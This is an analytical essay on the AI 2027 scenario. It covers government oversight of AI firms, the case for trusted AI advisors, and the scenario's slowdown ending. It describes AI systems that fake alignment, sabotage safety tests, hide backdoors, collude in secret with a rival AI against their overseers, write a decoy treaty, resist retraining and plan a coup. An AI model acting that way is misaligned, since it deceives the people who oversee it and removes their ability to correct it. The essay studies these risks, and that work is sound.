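The members also discuss, with Safer-3's help, whether the Spec should balance everyone's interests, whether "everyone" includes foreigners, and whether the committee itself needs safeguards against becoming too power-hungry. They mostly avoid answering. An appendix to *AI 2027* predicts that the arrangement can't last, because people would eventually realize how much power the committee has and demand that it return that power to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to either comply or subvert democracy, and the appendix considers both plausible.

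Members who want to share power could alert the press or Congress. Congress could do little if every AI in the government, the economy and the military opposed it, but neither side of a divided committee could easily use the AIs. If the conflict became public, some members might be unwilling to defend the less democratic position. Control could then pass to Congress and perhaps, through later elections, to the public.

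Some members might want power, and others might fear that an honest superintelligence would uncover their past crimes if more people could question it. They could purge, outvote or buy off the members who objected. The AI could also make a takeover unusually easy, with little risk of failure and no violence. In the appendix's forecast, the main struggle takes place in 2028, and by 2030 the members know who has won, even if outsiders do not.

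The story never reveals the winner, but some details of its happy ending are worrying. In 2029, people have a superintelligent advisor on their phones that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, and its AI is good enough at public relations to smooth over a lot of dissent. In this ending, "human control" could mean permanent control by ten to twenty people. The AI Futures Project's later plan would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

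### Could a government set up such a committee?

The October committee is fairly easy to create legally because OpenBrain agrees to it. Creating one without a company's consent would be much harder. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) concluded that robust government oversight would almost certainly require new legislation. Officials could achieve some of the goals of such oversight with existing powers, and LawAI considered the Defense Production Act and conditions on federal funding among the most promising.

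In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Act clearly lets the government have its orders for an existing product filled first. Its broader powers to force companies to accept contracts, and to allocate goods and services, are largely untested. Forcing a company to retrain its model would be even harder to justify because a retrained model looks like a new product, and forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment.

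The Oversight Committee's most important power is over the Spec, and therefore over how OpenBrain trains its models. A court would be least likely to let the government take this kind of power under the Act. But Rozenshtein also thinks Hegseth might not need to win in court, because a credible threat could be enough to change a company's behavior. Something like this happens in *AI 2027*, where the companies accept a deal instead of fighting.

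The government could also get seats on companies' boards by buying or demanding shares. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a reported proposal by OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to give the government 5% of their shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50%, with board seats that would let the government block harmful decisions. *AI*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warns that officials on the boards of competing companies would all represent the same owner and could end up coordinating the whole industry. The merger in *AI 2027* would go further and eliminate competition between companies. The legal basis for government stakes is also shaky. Lawfare found that the laws the Defense Department cited for its existing stakes don't clearly authorize them, and the Defense Production Act doesn't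 mention equity.

People who study nationalization disagree about how much these obstacles matter. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) think the government is unlikely to consolidate AI development in a single project, and expect it to gain influence over the companies gradually, through many different policies. Their prediction fits the October committee better than the November merger. One reader suggests in reply that a very worried government would find a way around the economic and legal problems. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard agrees that a determined government can change the law, but warns from experience at a leading AI company that such companies are "fickle and temperamental" and can't be run like steel foundries. The employee protests that save OpenBrain's CEO illustrate this, but AI does most of the company's work by then, so the employees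 might have less leverage than the story gives them.

The closest real body so far, the Super Intelligence Force, is much weaker. None of its reported work resembles a vote on whether a company may keep using a model. President Trump announced it in October 2026 to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Four officials lead it, and its charter gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. At Agent-4's pace, that would be enough time for about 17 years of algorithmic progress. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force commissioned a study of AI risks at its first official meeting and discussed no new laws or rules. One of its leaders will build a system for companies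 to report hacks and other incidents.

The fictional committee's secrecy is easier to believe. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, August 2026) described a new process between the White House and AI companies that could influence how the companies develop advanced AI. Many details of that process are confidential.

Others want Congress to have a larger role. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes a committee of legislators to deal with the dangers of automated AI research. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission with public and private members, like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both would be more accountable than the Oversight Committee, but the Vice President's complaint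 about speed would also apply to them. The 9/11 Commission took about 20 months to report, more than twice as long as the whole takeoff in the race ending.

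## The argument that trustworthy AI advice would improve government

In October 2027, the Oversight Committee must choose between two camps of researchers, though most of its members can't judge the evidence themselves. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed accounts of how superhuman AI might develop, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that AI advisors could eventually settle many disputes of this kind.

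Shulman starts from the premise that governing is mostly mental work. Journalists, scientists, civil servants, politicians and voters all gather information and make judgements, and AI should have its largest effects on tasks like these. People now treat many of these judgements as matters of opinion, such as what a foreign leader intends or what a new law will do. Shulman thinks AI could improve on them because some people already answer such questions better than others, and AI could put far more effort into each one.

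The advice would be useful even when it was uncertain. When the evidence makes a claim 70% likely, people who benefit from the claim tend to act as if it were certain, and their opponents act as if it were false. A minister would do better with an accurate estimate of 70% than with either side's view.

The next step is to check that the AI is honest. Developers could train a model to predict events it has not seen, then use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what it actually believes. Political rivals could each do this with their own computer scientists. If their models kept giving the same answers, a voter who understood none of the technology would have a reason to believe those answers. Shulman compares this to the way scientists of every religion agree on how long ago the dinosaurs lived.

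Officials could then follow good advice with less risk to their careers, because they could point to that advice if things went wrong. Newspapers could print the honest AI's findings alongside each party's claims. Misreporting the AI's answer would be as easy to catch as an arithmetic error. Voters could ask the AI which party would leave them better off in four years. Shulman thinks the political effect would be enormous even if only 5% of voters switched sides because of the answers.

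### COVID-19 as a worked example

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he goes through from beginning to end. At every stage, somebody has to obtain the advice, believe it and act on it.

| Stage | What the AI would advise | Who must obtain it | Who must believe it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Prepare for a pandemic, probably a coronavirus | Health and finance ministries | Politicians who get little credit for preventing a disaster | Spend tens of billions of dollars a year |
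| First patients in Wuhan | Report the outbreak now, because it could cost trillions | Local officials and national leaders | Leaders who would otherwise rely on local reports | Pass on bad news, stop flights, trace contacts |
| Early testing in the US | Get a working test out, whoever makes it | The White House | The President, against an agency's advice | Overrule the agency |
| Vaccine development | Pay more in advance and test faster | The President, regulators, European buyers | Officials who fear blame for wasted money | Fund vaccines that might fail |
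| Vaccination | Vaccines help the people who distrust them | Voters | Voters, perhaps from an AI that their own side built | Get vaccinated |

The first stage is the weakest evidence that governments mainly lacked information. Experts already knew that a coronavirus was a likely cause of the next pandemic. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. Even a 1% annual chance of such a pandemic would then mean an expected loss of $100 billion a year. An AI might have made this argument more persuasively, but governments already had the facts and didn't act on them.

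The outbreak in Wuhan supports Shulman's argument better. Local officials may have held back bad news to avoid a panic that could hurt their careers. An AI that read every newspaper and report could have warned the national leadership, and another could have helped the local officials justify telling the truth. But both AIs would depend on good data, which officials might withhold if they were already hiding an outbreak from their superiors.

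The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing a COVID-19 test in mid-January 2020, but its first kits failed. According to Shulman, the CDC also stopped anyone else from testing in the meantime. He imagines an AI advisor that the President trusts explaining how the delay would hurt his chances of re-election, and telling him to override the agency's objections.

The advice on vaccines would appeal to the same motive. Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's program to pay for mass production in advance, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks spending at least ten times more would have been worthwhile. He says European governments that haggled over prices lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. An AI advisor could have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see quickly whether a vaccine works.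 It could also have pointed out each avoidable delay, such as a commission going home for the weekend instead of deciding three days earlier.

Britain's official Covid inquiry supports Shulman's view that speed was extremely valuable. RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) reported the inquiry's estimate that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%. The inquiry also concluded that voluntary measures before March 16 might have made a lockdown unnecessary, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The death estimate comes from modelling, so it is uncertain. A better forecast also might not have saved those lives, because ministers would have had to act on it by imposing unpopular restrictions before most of the predicted deaths occurred.

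### Why good strategic advice might come late

Lukas Finnveden, who credits Shulman with many of his ideas, works on "AI for epistemics", meaning AI that helps people find out what is true. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), he distinguishes "understanding", such as forecasting, policy development and geopolitical strategy, from "building", such as coding and AI research. Developers can usually train AI more easily for building than for understanding because they get clear feedback, such as whether a program works. Technical problems are also easier to model mathematically and to split into parts. Answering a question about a treaty, by contrast, requires messy evidence from many fields, and the people judging the answer often have political reasons to prefer one.

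Forecasting illustrates the problem because feedback is scarcer for longer-range forecasts. AIs can write, answer and grade huge numbers of questions about tomorrow's news. For events one to twelve months away, Finnveden expects there to be too little data to train strong intuitions, but enough to learn which kinds of reasoning work. For events more than a year away, developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what had worked on the shorter forecasts.

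Shulman says a related difficulty is that the world has only one history. A developer can test predictions about a million workers' careers almost independently. But a model that learns about the 2008 recession in training also learns something about unemployment and health in the following years, so questions about those no longer test its foresight. Finnveden suggests training models only on old data and asking them what happened next. This is hard in practice, partly because websites update old articles in ways that reveal later events.

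Many of the questions officials face in *AI 2027* are difficult because they arise only once and their answers come much later. One example is whether China would keep to a treaty for five years. A government could therefore have AI that excels at programming before it has AI that gives good advice on whether to slow AI development.

Finnveden wants AI companies and governments to see good AI advice early so that they start investing in it. These organizations will probably have the best access to the strongest models, and their decisions matter most. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", since almost nobody powerful wants a takeover but many underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the danger, he would lower his estimate of the probability of a takeover by more than half.

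That estimate assumes that people who understood the risk would be able and willing to avoid it. Some of the Oversight Committee's skeptics might have accepted a good estimate of the danger from Agent-4 and still voted to continue because they feared China more. An advisor would have to change their minds about China too, or help them negotiate.

Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), also by Finnveden, gives two more reasons to start early. A new institution needs time to earn a reputation for accuracy. People are also more willing to accept a method before they know which side its answers will favor. Two parties might agree today to give weight to an AI's analysis of immigration, each expecting it to prove them right. Once the analysis is published, the party it contradicts has a reason to find fault with the method.

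Human forecasting with explicit probabilities and scores has never caught on widely, which is one reason to doubt that officials would be interested in AI advice. Finnveden guesses that these methods help, but not enough for an outsider to beat experienced professionals, and that professions are slow to change. He expects AI to do better, because developers already score models numerically and AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts. The forecasting site Metaculus found in 2026 that the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with professionals on questions about events a few months ahead, which removes one reason to ignore them.

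### When the tools become easy to build

By 2026, Forethought saw a different obstacle to these tools. *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that the main obstacle two years earlier was the quality of the underlying models, but that many useful tools could now work with existing models and nobody has put in the effort to build them. This obstacle should also shrink as AI takes over research and software development, because anyone with enough computing power could use it to design and build the tools and run experiments.

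The hard part then becomes getting the computing power, getting people to trust and use the right tools, and checking whether the tools' answers are true. In *AI 2027*, the need for computing power would widen OpenBrain's lead over officials, because the company has far more of it than any government office.

Forethought worries that trust in AI tools can reinforce itself, because people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre tool that arrived first could keep its position by recommending itself and criticizing its rivals. Forethought therefore wants tools that outsiders can audit. It doubts that developing AI tools later would reduce this problem, since some tool will always be first.

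AI answers are easiest to check when they are forecasts, because events eventually confirm or refute them. Answers to conceptual questions, such as which digital minds deserve moral consideration, are much harder to check. If developers reward an AI for answers that people find helpful, they may unknowingly get one that is persuasive instead of correct. They could use other AIs as judges, but errors in the first judges might then grow as later systems learned from them. Developers could also use human judges, but these become relatively more expensive as AI does more of the other work.

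Even with faster research, developers may have to wait for records of how people make wise decisions, because people produce these at human speed. Forethought suggests collecting such data now. For a government, this could mean recording what its advisors predicted and why, so that a later AI could learn from their mistakes.

Better tools might also speed up the takeoff they are meant to help with. A reader's comment on *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that an AI that is better at finding the truth will also be better at AI research, since good research depends heavily on good reasoning. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, Qureshi replies that the extra hype and investment would be tiny compared with the billions of dollars already going into AI. She recommends lower-risk tools, such as fact checkers, over ones that depend on planning or persuasion. An example of the lower-risk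 kind, from Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), is software that highlights persuasive but misleading sentences.

Qureshi thinks companies will build some of this anyway, such as forecasting for financial traders, but that waiting for the rest could mean getting it only after AGI has arrived. A few months' delay could matter if, for example, two governments needed a way to verify a safety agreement before either had dangerous AI.

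### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

If very good AI advice is coming, a government might reasonably leave its hardest problems until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in the process, and think AI may soon make today's manual searches for new drugs look like wasted effort. But they also give three reasons not to wait.

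A problem may arise before AI can help with it. For instance, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the balance of power. The Oversight Committee also votes before it has an AI advisor it can trust. Safer-3, the model that leaders come to trust in the slowdown ending, doesn't exist yet, and the committee can't rely on Agent-4 to tell it whether Agent-4 is lying.

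Some opportunities may also close early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and political terms are long enough that the people in office at the start of a takeoff may still be there at the end. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a country that has already won has no selfish reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that the winner of the AI race will share its gains. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of getting all of them give the same share on average, but the guarantee is worth more to anyone who values the first fifth more than the last. If value rose with the square root of the share, the guarantee would be worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2.

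Finally, early choices affect whether officials get AI advice and what kind they get. Procurement rules and privacy concerns could keep AI advisors out of government at a crucial moment. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Companies also decide whether an advisor will help a politician with purely selfish aims, and whether it will challenge his opinions or flatter him.

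This third reason is the most practical for governments because they can act on it now, without knowing which crises are coming. They can approve secure systems, train staff and agree on what should count as an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger point, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers, because a series of modest advances might otherwise never seem urgent enough to act on.

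### Whether the advice would be good enough

Shulman's case depends on three conditions, and an advisor could be useless if any one of them fails: the advisor must be competent, people must be able to verify its honesty, and officials must use its advice.

Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that no amount of intelligence can answer some social questions without experiments that nobody can run. Shulman replied that some people already answer such questions better than others, so there must be some skill involved. He also suggested testing methods of reasoning on the past, for instance by asking whether an AI with only the data available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics.

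His reply is more convincing for questions that events will eventually answer than for questions of value, such as how much risk of catastrophe a country should accept to stay ahead of China. A commenter on *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that philosophy may not progress as fast as technology, and that only an understanding of how philosophy works could justify high confidence in AI's answers. One of the article's writers replies that they are aiming for something less ambitious: many measures that each help a little, plus some luck. The commenter fears that politicians will overlook the need for luck and conclude that AI companies have the problem under control.

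Officials could deal with some of this by asking narrower questions. An AI with a good record might reliably estimate how likely China is to accept a pause, while elected leaders decide how much a pause is worth. But forecasts are hard to separate from value judgments, since choosing which consequences to forecast reflects a view about what matters.

### Whether anyone could verify its honesty

An advisor's loyalty is much harder to check than its accuracy. A model can behave normally until it receives a secret signal and then serve someone else. Shulman thinks nobody can currently rule this out for a model from another company or country, just as Russia and China can't find every hidden flaw in Windows. Publishing the source code isn't enough, because people have planted flaws in open software too.

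Trustworthy advice is hardest to get early in a takeoff, when it might matter most. Once AI is a mature technology, each country can train its own advisor from textbook knowledge. Before that, a country that is behind needs help judging a deal with the leading country, which may refuse to hand over its model because the model is the source of its bargaining power.

Shulman answers that people can get useful help from an AI they don't trust. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a weaker but trusted AI could cross-examine a stronger one and reject any claim the stronger one couldn't support. He cites an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in its solutions to programming problems. The researchers made some progress in catching them, but their procedures didn't work perfectly. Programs are also easier to check than diplomatic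 advice, so the experiment is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that governments could check an AI's advice this way.

In *Project ideas*, Finnveden adds that what counts as verification depends on who is checking. An organization with its own AI developers could repeat key experiments or a whole training run. Busy legislators would have to rely on the AI's track record or on people they trust. A track record is poor protection against a scheming model, which could give honest advice for years and lie once, when the stakes were high enough. Finnveden therefore also wants red teams to train AIs to mislead as subtly as possible. If people who take advice from these AIs make terrible forecasts, officials should assume that a scheming advisor could fool them too.

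Agreement between rival parties' AIs would be better evidence, but only if the AIs were independent and hadn't, for instance, learned the same mistake from the same internet data.

### Whether officials would use it

MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials could listen to impartial experts today, but often choose advisors for their loyalty, ideology or personal ties. Officials might treat AI the same way and follow its advice only when they like it.

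*Epistemics and coordination*, a 2026 critique by a supporter of these tools, argues that resistance can even be reasonable. Many groups have used convincing arguments to get their way, so someone who can't find a flaw in the case for a strange conclusion may sensibly assume it is a trick. Better information also can't remove real conflicts of interest. A ruling party may block a fair reform because it correctly sees that it would lose power. The tools aren't neutral either, because someone has to decide which questions they address and how people deliberate over the answers.

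Shulman replies that advice doesn't have to convince everyone. Leaders want results that keep them in power, and they could use AIs that their own allies had built or audited. This is plausible for Trump and the vaccine in 2020, since a faster vaccine would have helped both the public and his campaign. But as Wiblin pointed out, the opposition could also ask its own AI how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman thinks that such a plan would horrify many people and that voters with honest AI would blame the right party. Good behavior by politicians would then depend on voters using honest AI, and voters have less reason than a president to spend time checking.

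An advisor built by a leader's allies might also simply agree with him. Shulman accepts that people prefer news that confirms their views, and that some might choose AI that does the same. His best guess is still that honest AI will win, partly because almost nobody would knowingly buy a service that lies to them.

Unequal uptake is another danger, because the people with the most computing power could use the best advice to outmaneuver everyone else. *Epistemics and coordination* warns that AI may help small groups collude before it helps whole societies cooperate. Qureshi thinks that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation, but she also wants many people to have the tools. *AI 2040* aims for this by having AI forecasters and advisors spread widely during a much slower takeoff.

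A commenter on *Epistemics and coordination* would focus on the executive branch and individual members of Congress, because making the general public reasonable is too difficult. This would probably get good advice to decision-makers faster. The critique's writer refuses to give up on democratic oversight, because they would rather accept a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe than even a brief period of near-dictatorship.

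## How leaders use trusted AI advice in the slowdown ending

By February 2028, four months after the Oversight Committee votes to slow down, American leaders have roughly the kind of advisor Shulman hoped for. Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every mental task. OpenBrain's CEO consults it on most decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Its copies try to predict the hundred questions leaders are most likely to ask, and write a full report on each in advance. If a leader asks something else, Safer-3 can produce a thoughtful report 100 times faster than the best human analysts.

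Leaders have fairly indirect reasons to trust Safer-3. Researchers could read Safer-1's reasoning and see where its goals departed from the Spec. They tried many training methods, checking the results each time, and arrived at Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning people can still read. Safer-3 has a more powerful design that Safer-2 can understand but people can't. Leaders therefore rely on Safer-3 partly because researchers rely on Safer-2's examination of it.

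### Three options and the President's choice

When American leaders ask Safer-3 to help chart a path forward, it describes three strategies:

- **Hold back.** The United States keeps its AIs contained. If China lets its own AIs improve themselves and puts them to work in its army and economy, China ends up with an overwhelming advantage.
- **Race to win.** The United States builds up superintelligence until it can crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". China might notice and start a war, perhaps a nuclear one, and it is already making vague threats.
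- **Make a deal.** Each side gets most of what it wants, avoids a war and has more time to manage the arrival of advanced AI.

Diplomats had already discussed all of these ideas in December: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two countries' research and setting up an international regulator. Engineers on both sides had been working on ways to enforce an agreement. The talks failed because neither government wanted to appear to give in, and neither believed the technology could guarantee the other's honesty. Safer-3 gives leaders a clearer account of the consequences, but it doesn't remove either obstacle.

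The President consults his advisors and the committee, then decides to race. His strategy is "We win, they lose", a phrase *AI 2027* traces to the investor Marc Andreessen in a footnote. He reasons that China might not go to war, and that if it did, the two sides could probably make a deal before anyone used nuclear weapons.

Another footnote contains the best argument against the President's choice. Even Safer-3 is unsure about "unknown unknowns" that could make people lose control of its successors, and it thinks it could reduce this risk if it were allowed to proceed more cautiously. A deal could also have slowed the spread of AI through the economy and steered it away from weapons. An honest advisor would presumably have told the President this, so he probably had this information when he decided.

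Two presidents could believe all of Safer-3's advice and still choose differently. Suppose that total victory is worth 100 points and war is worth 0, and that Safer-3 thinks racing has a 30% chance of causing a war. Racing is then worth 70 points on average. A President who values a deal at 80 points should make one. A President who hates the idea of sharing the future with China, and values a deal at only 50, should race as long as the chance of war is below 50%. Better forecasts would help both of them, but they would still have to decide how much they mind sharing power.

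The President chooses the goal here, and Safer-3 sets out the plans. The committee could probably have overruled him, but it seems to go along. Safer-3 doesn't refuse either, because its alignment makes it loyal to the Spec, and so to the people in charge under it, even when they choose a path that it considers riskier.

The President's fear of falling behind is realistic. On his podcast, Ross Douthat asked US Vice President JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, by a blogger, treats this answer as proof that the scenario had failed to make leaders take a pause seriously. A commenter disagreed and thought it was a very good sign that Vance hadn't dismissed the idea. His answer fits either reading, but it suggests that a real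 leader could understand the danger of misalignment and still worry more about China.

In April, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence. People disagree about whether Safer-4 is aligned, and if it isn't, nobody will find out until it is too late. Its tests look good, but AIs wrote most of them, along with most of the safety case, which is the argument that the model is safe to use. Some people beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind in the race. A deal in February might have allowed that time.

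### The June summit

In June, American and Chinese leaders hold another summit while their factories build robots and drones for war. Some American delegates wear earpieces to get advice from Safer-4, and the Chinese delegates have custom laptops linked to their own new model, DeepCent-2. People follow the formalities, but the AIs steer the negotiations on both sides.

Any delegate could ignore the advice and say something else, but this would take a lot of confidence. Safer-4 is much better at politics than Bismarck was, and a delegate who improvised would be up against another superintelligence. Delegates would find it hard to use their power to refuse, because they would need to know when the advice was wrong.

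Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned, and American diplomats try to warn their Chinese counterparts. They first offer to prove it if China hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, which is sensible even though the warning is true. The American government is trying to win a race against them, and the weights would let it copy China's most valuable strategic asset and search it for weaknesses.

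The Americans then offer a set of tests, designed by Safer-4, that China can run in its own datacenters. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The American diplomats suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has been in charge of datacenter security. The conversation makes no further progress.

The first offer required China to trust America, and the second required it to trust the computers that DeepCent-2 was guarding. China could have tried the method OpenBrain used in October, which was to question isolated copies of the model on machines the model didn't control. But OpenBrain had slowed down to do this, and its AI was much less capable. A neutral country might have run the tests instead, although by 2028 no other country had AI capable of interpreting the results.

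Chinese leaders trust DeepCent-2 because it has given them a great deal of convincing evidence. Trusting an advisor because of evidence it supplied is a mistake, and it matters most when the advisor secretly serves someone else. The Americans have better evidence about Safer-4, because people could read the reasoning of the earlier models it was developed from. But by June the Americans also depend on tests that AIs wrote.

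### The bargain behind the treaty

In July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without telling its Chinese overseers. It might use euphemisms in public documents, which Safer-4 would understand and DeepCent-2 could later deny. It admits that it is completely misaligned and cares nothing for China. It wants to collect power, computing resources and certain kinds of information forever, and offers to betray China.

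The two AIs use something like a game-theoretic calculation to agree on a split. Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 do almost anything on Earth, including replacing the Chinese government with an American puppet state if DeepCent-2 gets a few percent more of the space resources in return.

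Safer-4 bargains partly for things nobody has asked it to get. It tells DeepCent-2 that its American masters aren't yet ambitious enough to realize their destiny, but that one day it will help them fill the universe with utopian colonies. It may be right about what they will want, but it has still set a negotiating goal for its leaders and will tell them about it afterwards. An advisor with more modest instructions might have asked them first.

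The AIs also write a decoy treaty, which gives both countries practically everything they want. The AIs will design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty, and computer chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries will replace their old chips and AIs under international monitoring. The same system will also secretly enforce the private bargain.

This arrangement needs no goodwill between the two countries. If China broke the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs Consensus-1, as well as all of America's. Either country could hide a few datacenters, but once most of its chips are new, its own systems will be searching for them. The arrangement is weakest at the beginning, when only a few percent of the chips are new and a country could cheat without losing much, so both countries replace their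 chips at the same pace and can start with the most important ones.

Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later orders and above attempts to retrain it, so a future President or Congress would find it much harder to leave than an ordinary treaty. The administration agrees to this four months before an election. The permanence makes the promise credible to China, but it also binds American voters to terms that their leaders haven't shown them.

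### Who knows what

Safer-4 gives the White House an accurate account of the whole discussion. DeepCent-2 gives its own government only the decoy.

| Who | What they learn in July | What they can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| American leaders | The treaty and the secret bargain, including the offer to betray China | Whether China is replacing its chips | Safer-4's reading of the hidden messages, and its honesty |
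| Chinese leaders | A mutually acceptable peace treaty | Whether America is replacing its chips | That DeepCent-2 negotiated for China, and that Consensus-1 enforces only the terms they saw |
| The public in both countries | The same peace treaty | Almost nothing | Their governments |

American leaders can therefore refuse the real bargain, while Chinese leaders, who don't know it exists, can refuse only the decoy. Even if the White House decided to warn them, it would struggle to convince them. The AIs might by now be able to build very good lie detectors, so American officials could repeat the warning while connected to one. But China wouldn't trust an American lie detector, and DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged a Chinese one.

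American leaders can't decode the messages themselves, so they are better informed than Chinese leaders only because their AI is honest. If Safer-4 were misaligned, it could make up a different conversation in its report, and officials would have no obvious way to tell.

Both governments sign the deal. The AIs argue convincingly that each country can verify the other's compliance, people are uneasy about the speed of events, and the public wants a deal. This removes the two obstacles from December, because neither side has to trust the other or look as if it lost. The President ends up with something like Safer-3's third option, but after five months of arms racing and with a much less trustworthy AI negotiating for the other side.

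Critics disagree about whether two AIs could make such a deal. The race ending of *AI 2027* has a similar one in 2029, between Agent-5 and its Chinese rival. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that the weaker AI could check whether the stronger one was deceiving it while they designed their successor. Gatlen compares this to the "lemon problem" in used-car markets, where buyers who can't judge quality will pay very little. Checking might also take so long that human overseers became suspicious. By contrast, Max Harms, giving his own views in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), thinks superintelligences in this situation could probably design a successor that divided the resources fairly.

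Gatlen also worries about combining two AIs' values in one system. This is less of a problem in the slowdown ending, where Consensus-1 mainly has to enforce written terms. But DeepCent-2 would still have trouble checking for cheating, because Safer-4 is stronger. The peace of July 2028 depends on solving this technical problem, which nobody has yet done. The Americans might do even better if Safer-4 cheated, but if DeepCent-2 expected that, it could reject the deal and encourage China to fight. Gatlen notes that a weaker AI could still do great harm, for instance by getting its government to bomb the other side's datacenters.

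### Jobs and public services

By October, AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Copies of Safer-4 inside the government manage the transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. The economy and tax revenues are growing extremely fast, and politicians advised by Safer-4 show "an uncharacteristic generosity" to people who have lost out. Safer-4 also helps the Food and Drug Administration approve new treatments faster than ever before.

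People chose the basic goal. Every candidate in the March primaries supported a safety net, and in May both parties promised a basic income to anyone who lost a job. Safer-4 works out how to deliver that income. Elected politicians could still refuse to pay, but their decision is unusually easy because money is coming in so fast that they can help people who lose out without taking much from anyone else.

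The reason for the politicians' generosity is less clear. Safer-4 might have shown them that generosity was wise or popular, or it might have persuaded them in ways they didn't notice. The public's happiness is also hard to interpret, because OpenBrain has secretly instructed its public model to improve people's opinion of AI. Workers who lose their jobs can't refuse to be replaced, though they can vote, complain or ask an AI for advice.

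In 2029, people start to ask whether AI should also help choose society's goals. Some want to consult Safer-∞, the latest model, about how to avoid a life of empty luxury. Others object that it could so easily persuade humanity to adopt its own vision that an AI would be deciding their future. The government mostly lets people make their own choices, but it has to settle some questions for everyone, such as who owns resources in space, what rights digital minds should have, and whether people may use AI to convert their neighbors. *AI 2027* doesn't describe how the government settles these questions or how much the AI's advice counts.

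### The overthrow of China's government

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government tries to suppress them, but its AIs sabotage the effort. The protests turn into a bloodless coup, assisted by drones, and China holds democratic elections. The American and Chinese AIs had been planning this for years. Similar events happen elsewhere, and countries join a world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously under American control.

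The story doesn't show any American official ordering the coup. But Safer-4 accurately reported its conversation with DeepCent-2 in July 2028, so the White House knew that the Chinese AI would help overthrow its own government in return for something. The President, his successor or the Oversight Committee could presumably have ruled out a coup. Either they approved removing a government with which they had just made peace, or two AIs may have planned it without a clear human decision.

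The outcome of the slowdown ending closely resembles the strategy the President chose in February. America defeats the Chinese Communist Party when AIs bring down its government from the inside, without armed conflict. The July treaty prevents a war but doesn't change the aim of defeating the Party. Chinese voters get elections and may well prefer the new system, but nobody asked them whether they wanted foreign superintelligences to arrange it.

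Even the slowdown ending, the better of the two, is a mixed result. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's two endings as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power".

### Officials, alignment or computing power

Many of the same things happen in the race ending, but there both governments' AIs are misaligned, and their successor kills almost everyone. Before that, AI manages job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced. Politicians become generous, new medicines arrive every week, and America and China end their arms race by adopting that successor, the jointly designed Consensus-1, under international monitoring. An official or a voter would see little difference between the two endings for a year or more.

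The most important difference between the endings is whether the AI advisor is aligned. American officials in the slowdown ending aren't especially wise after October 2027. They choose to race in February 2028 and refuse to give researchers more time in April. Their most important good decision is the October vote, which makes an aligned advisor possible. They also keep the 2028 election mostly fair. Officials have to do much more in *AI 2040*, where the two governments deliberately slow AI down. *Introducing Plan A* describes America in that scenario as wise "by narrative fiat".

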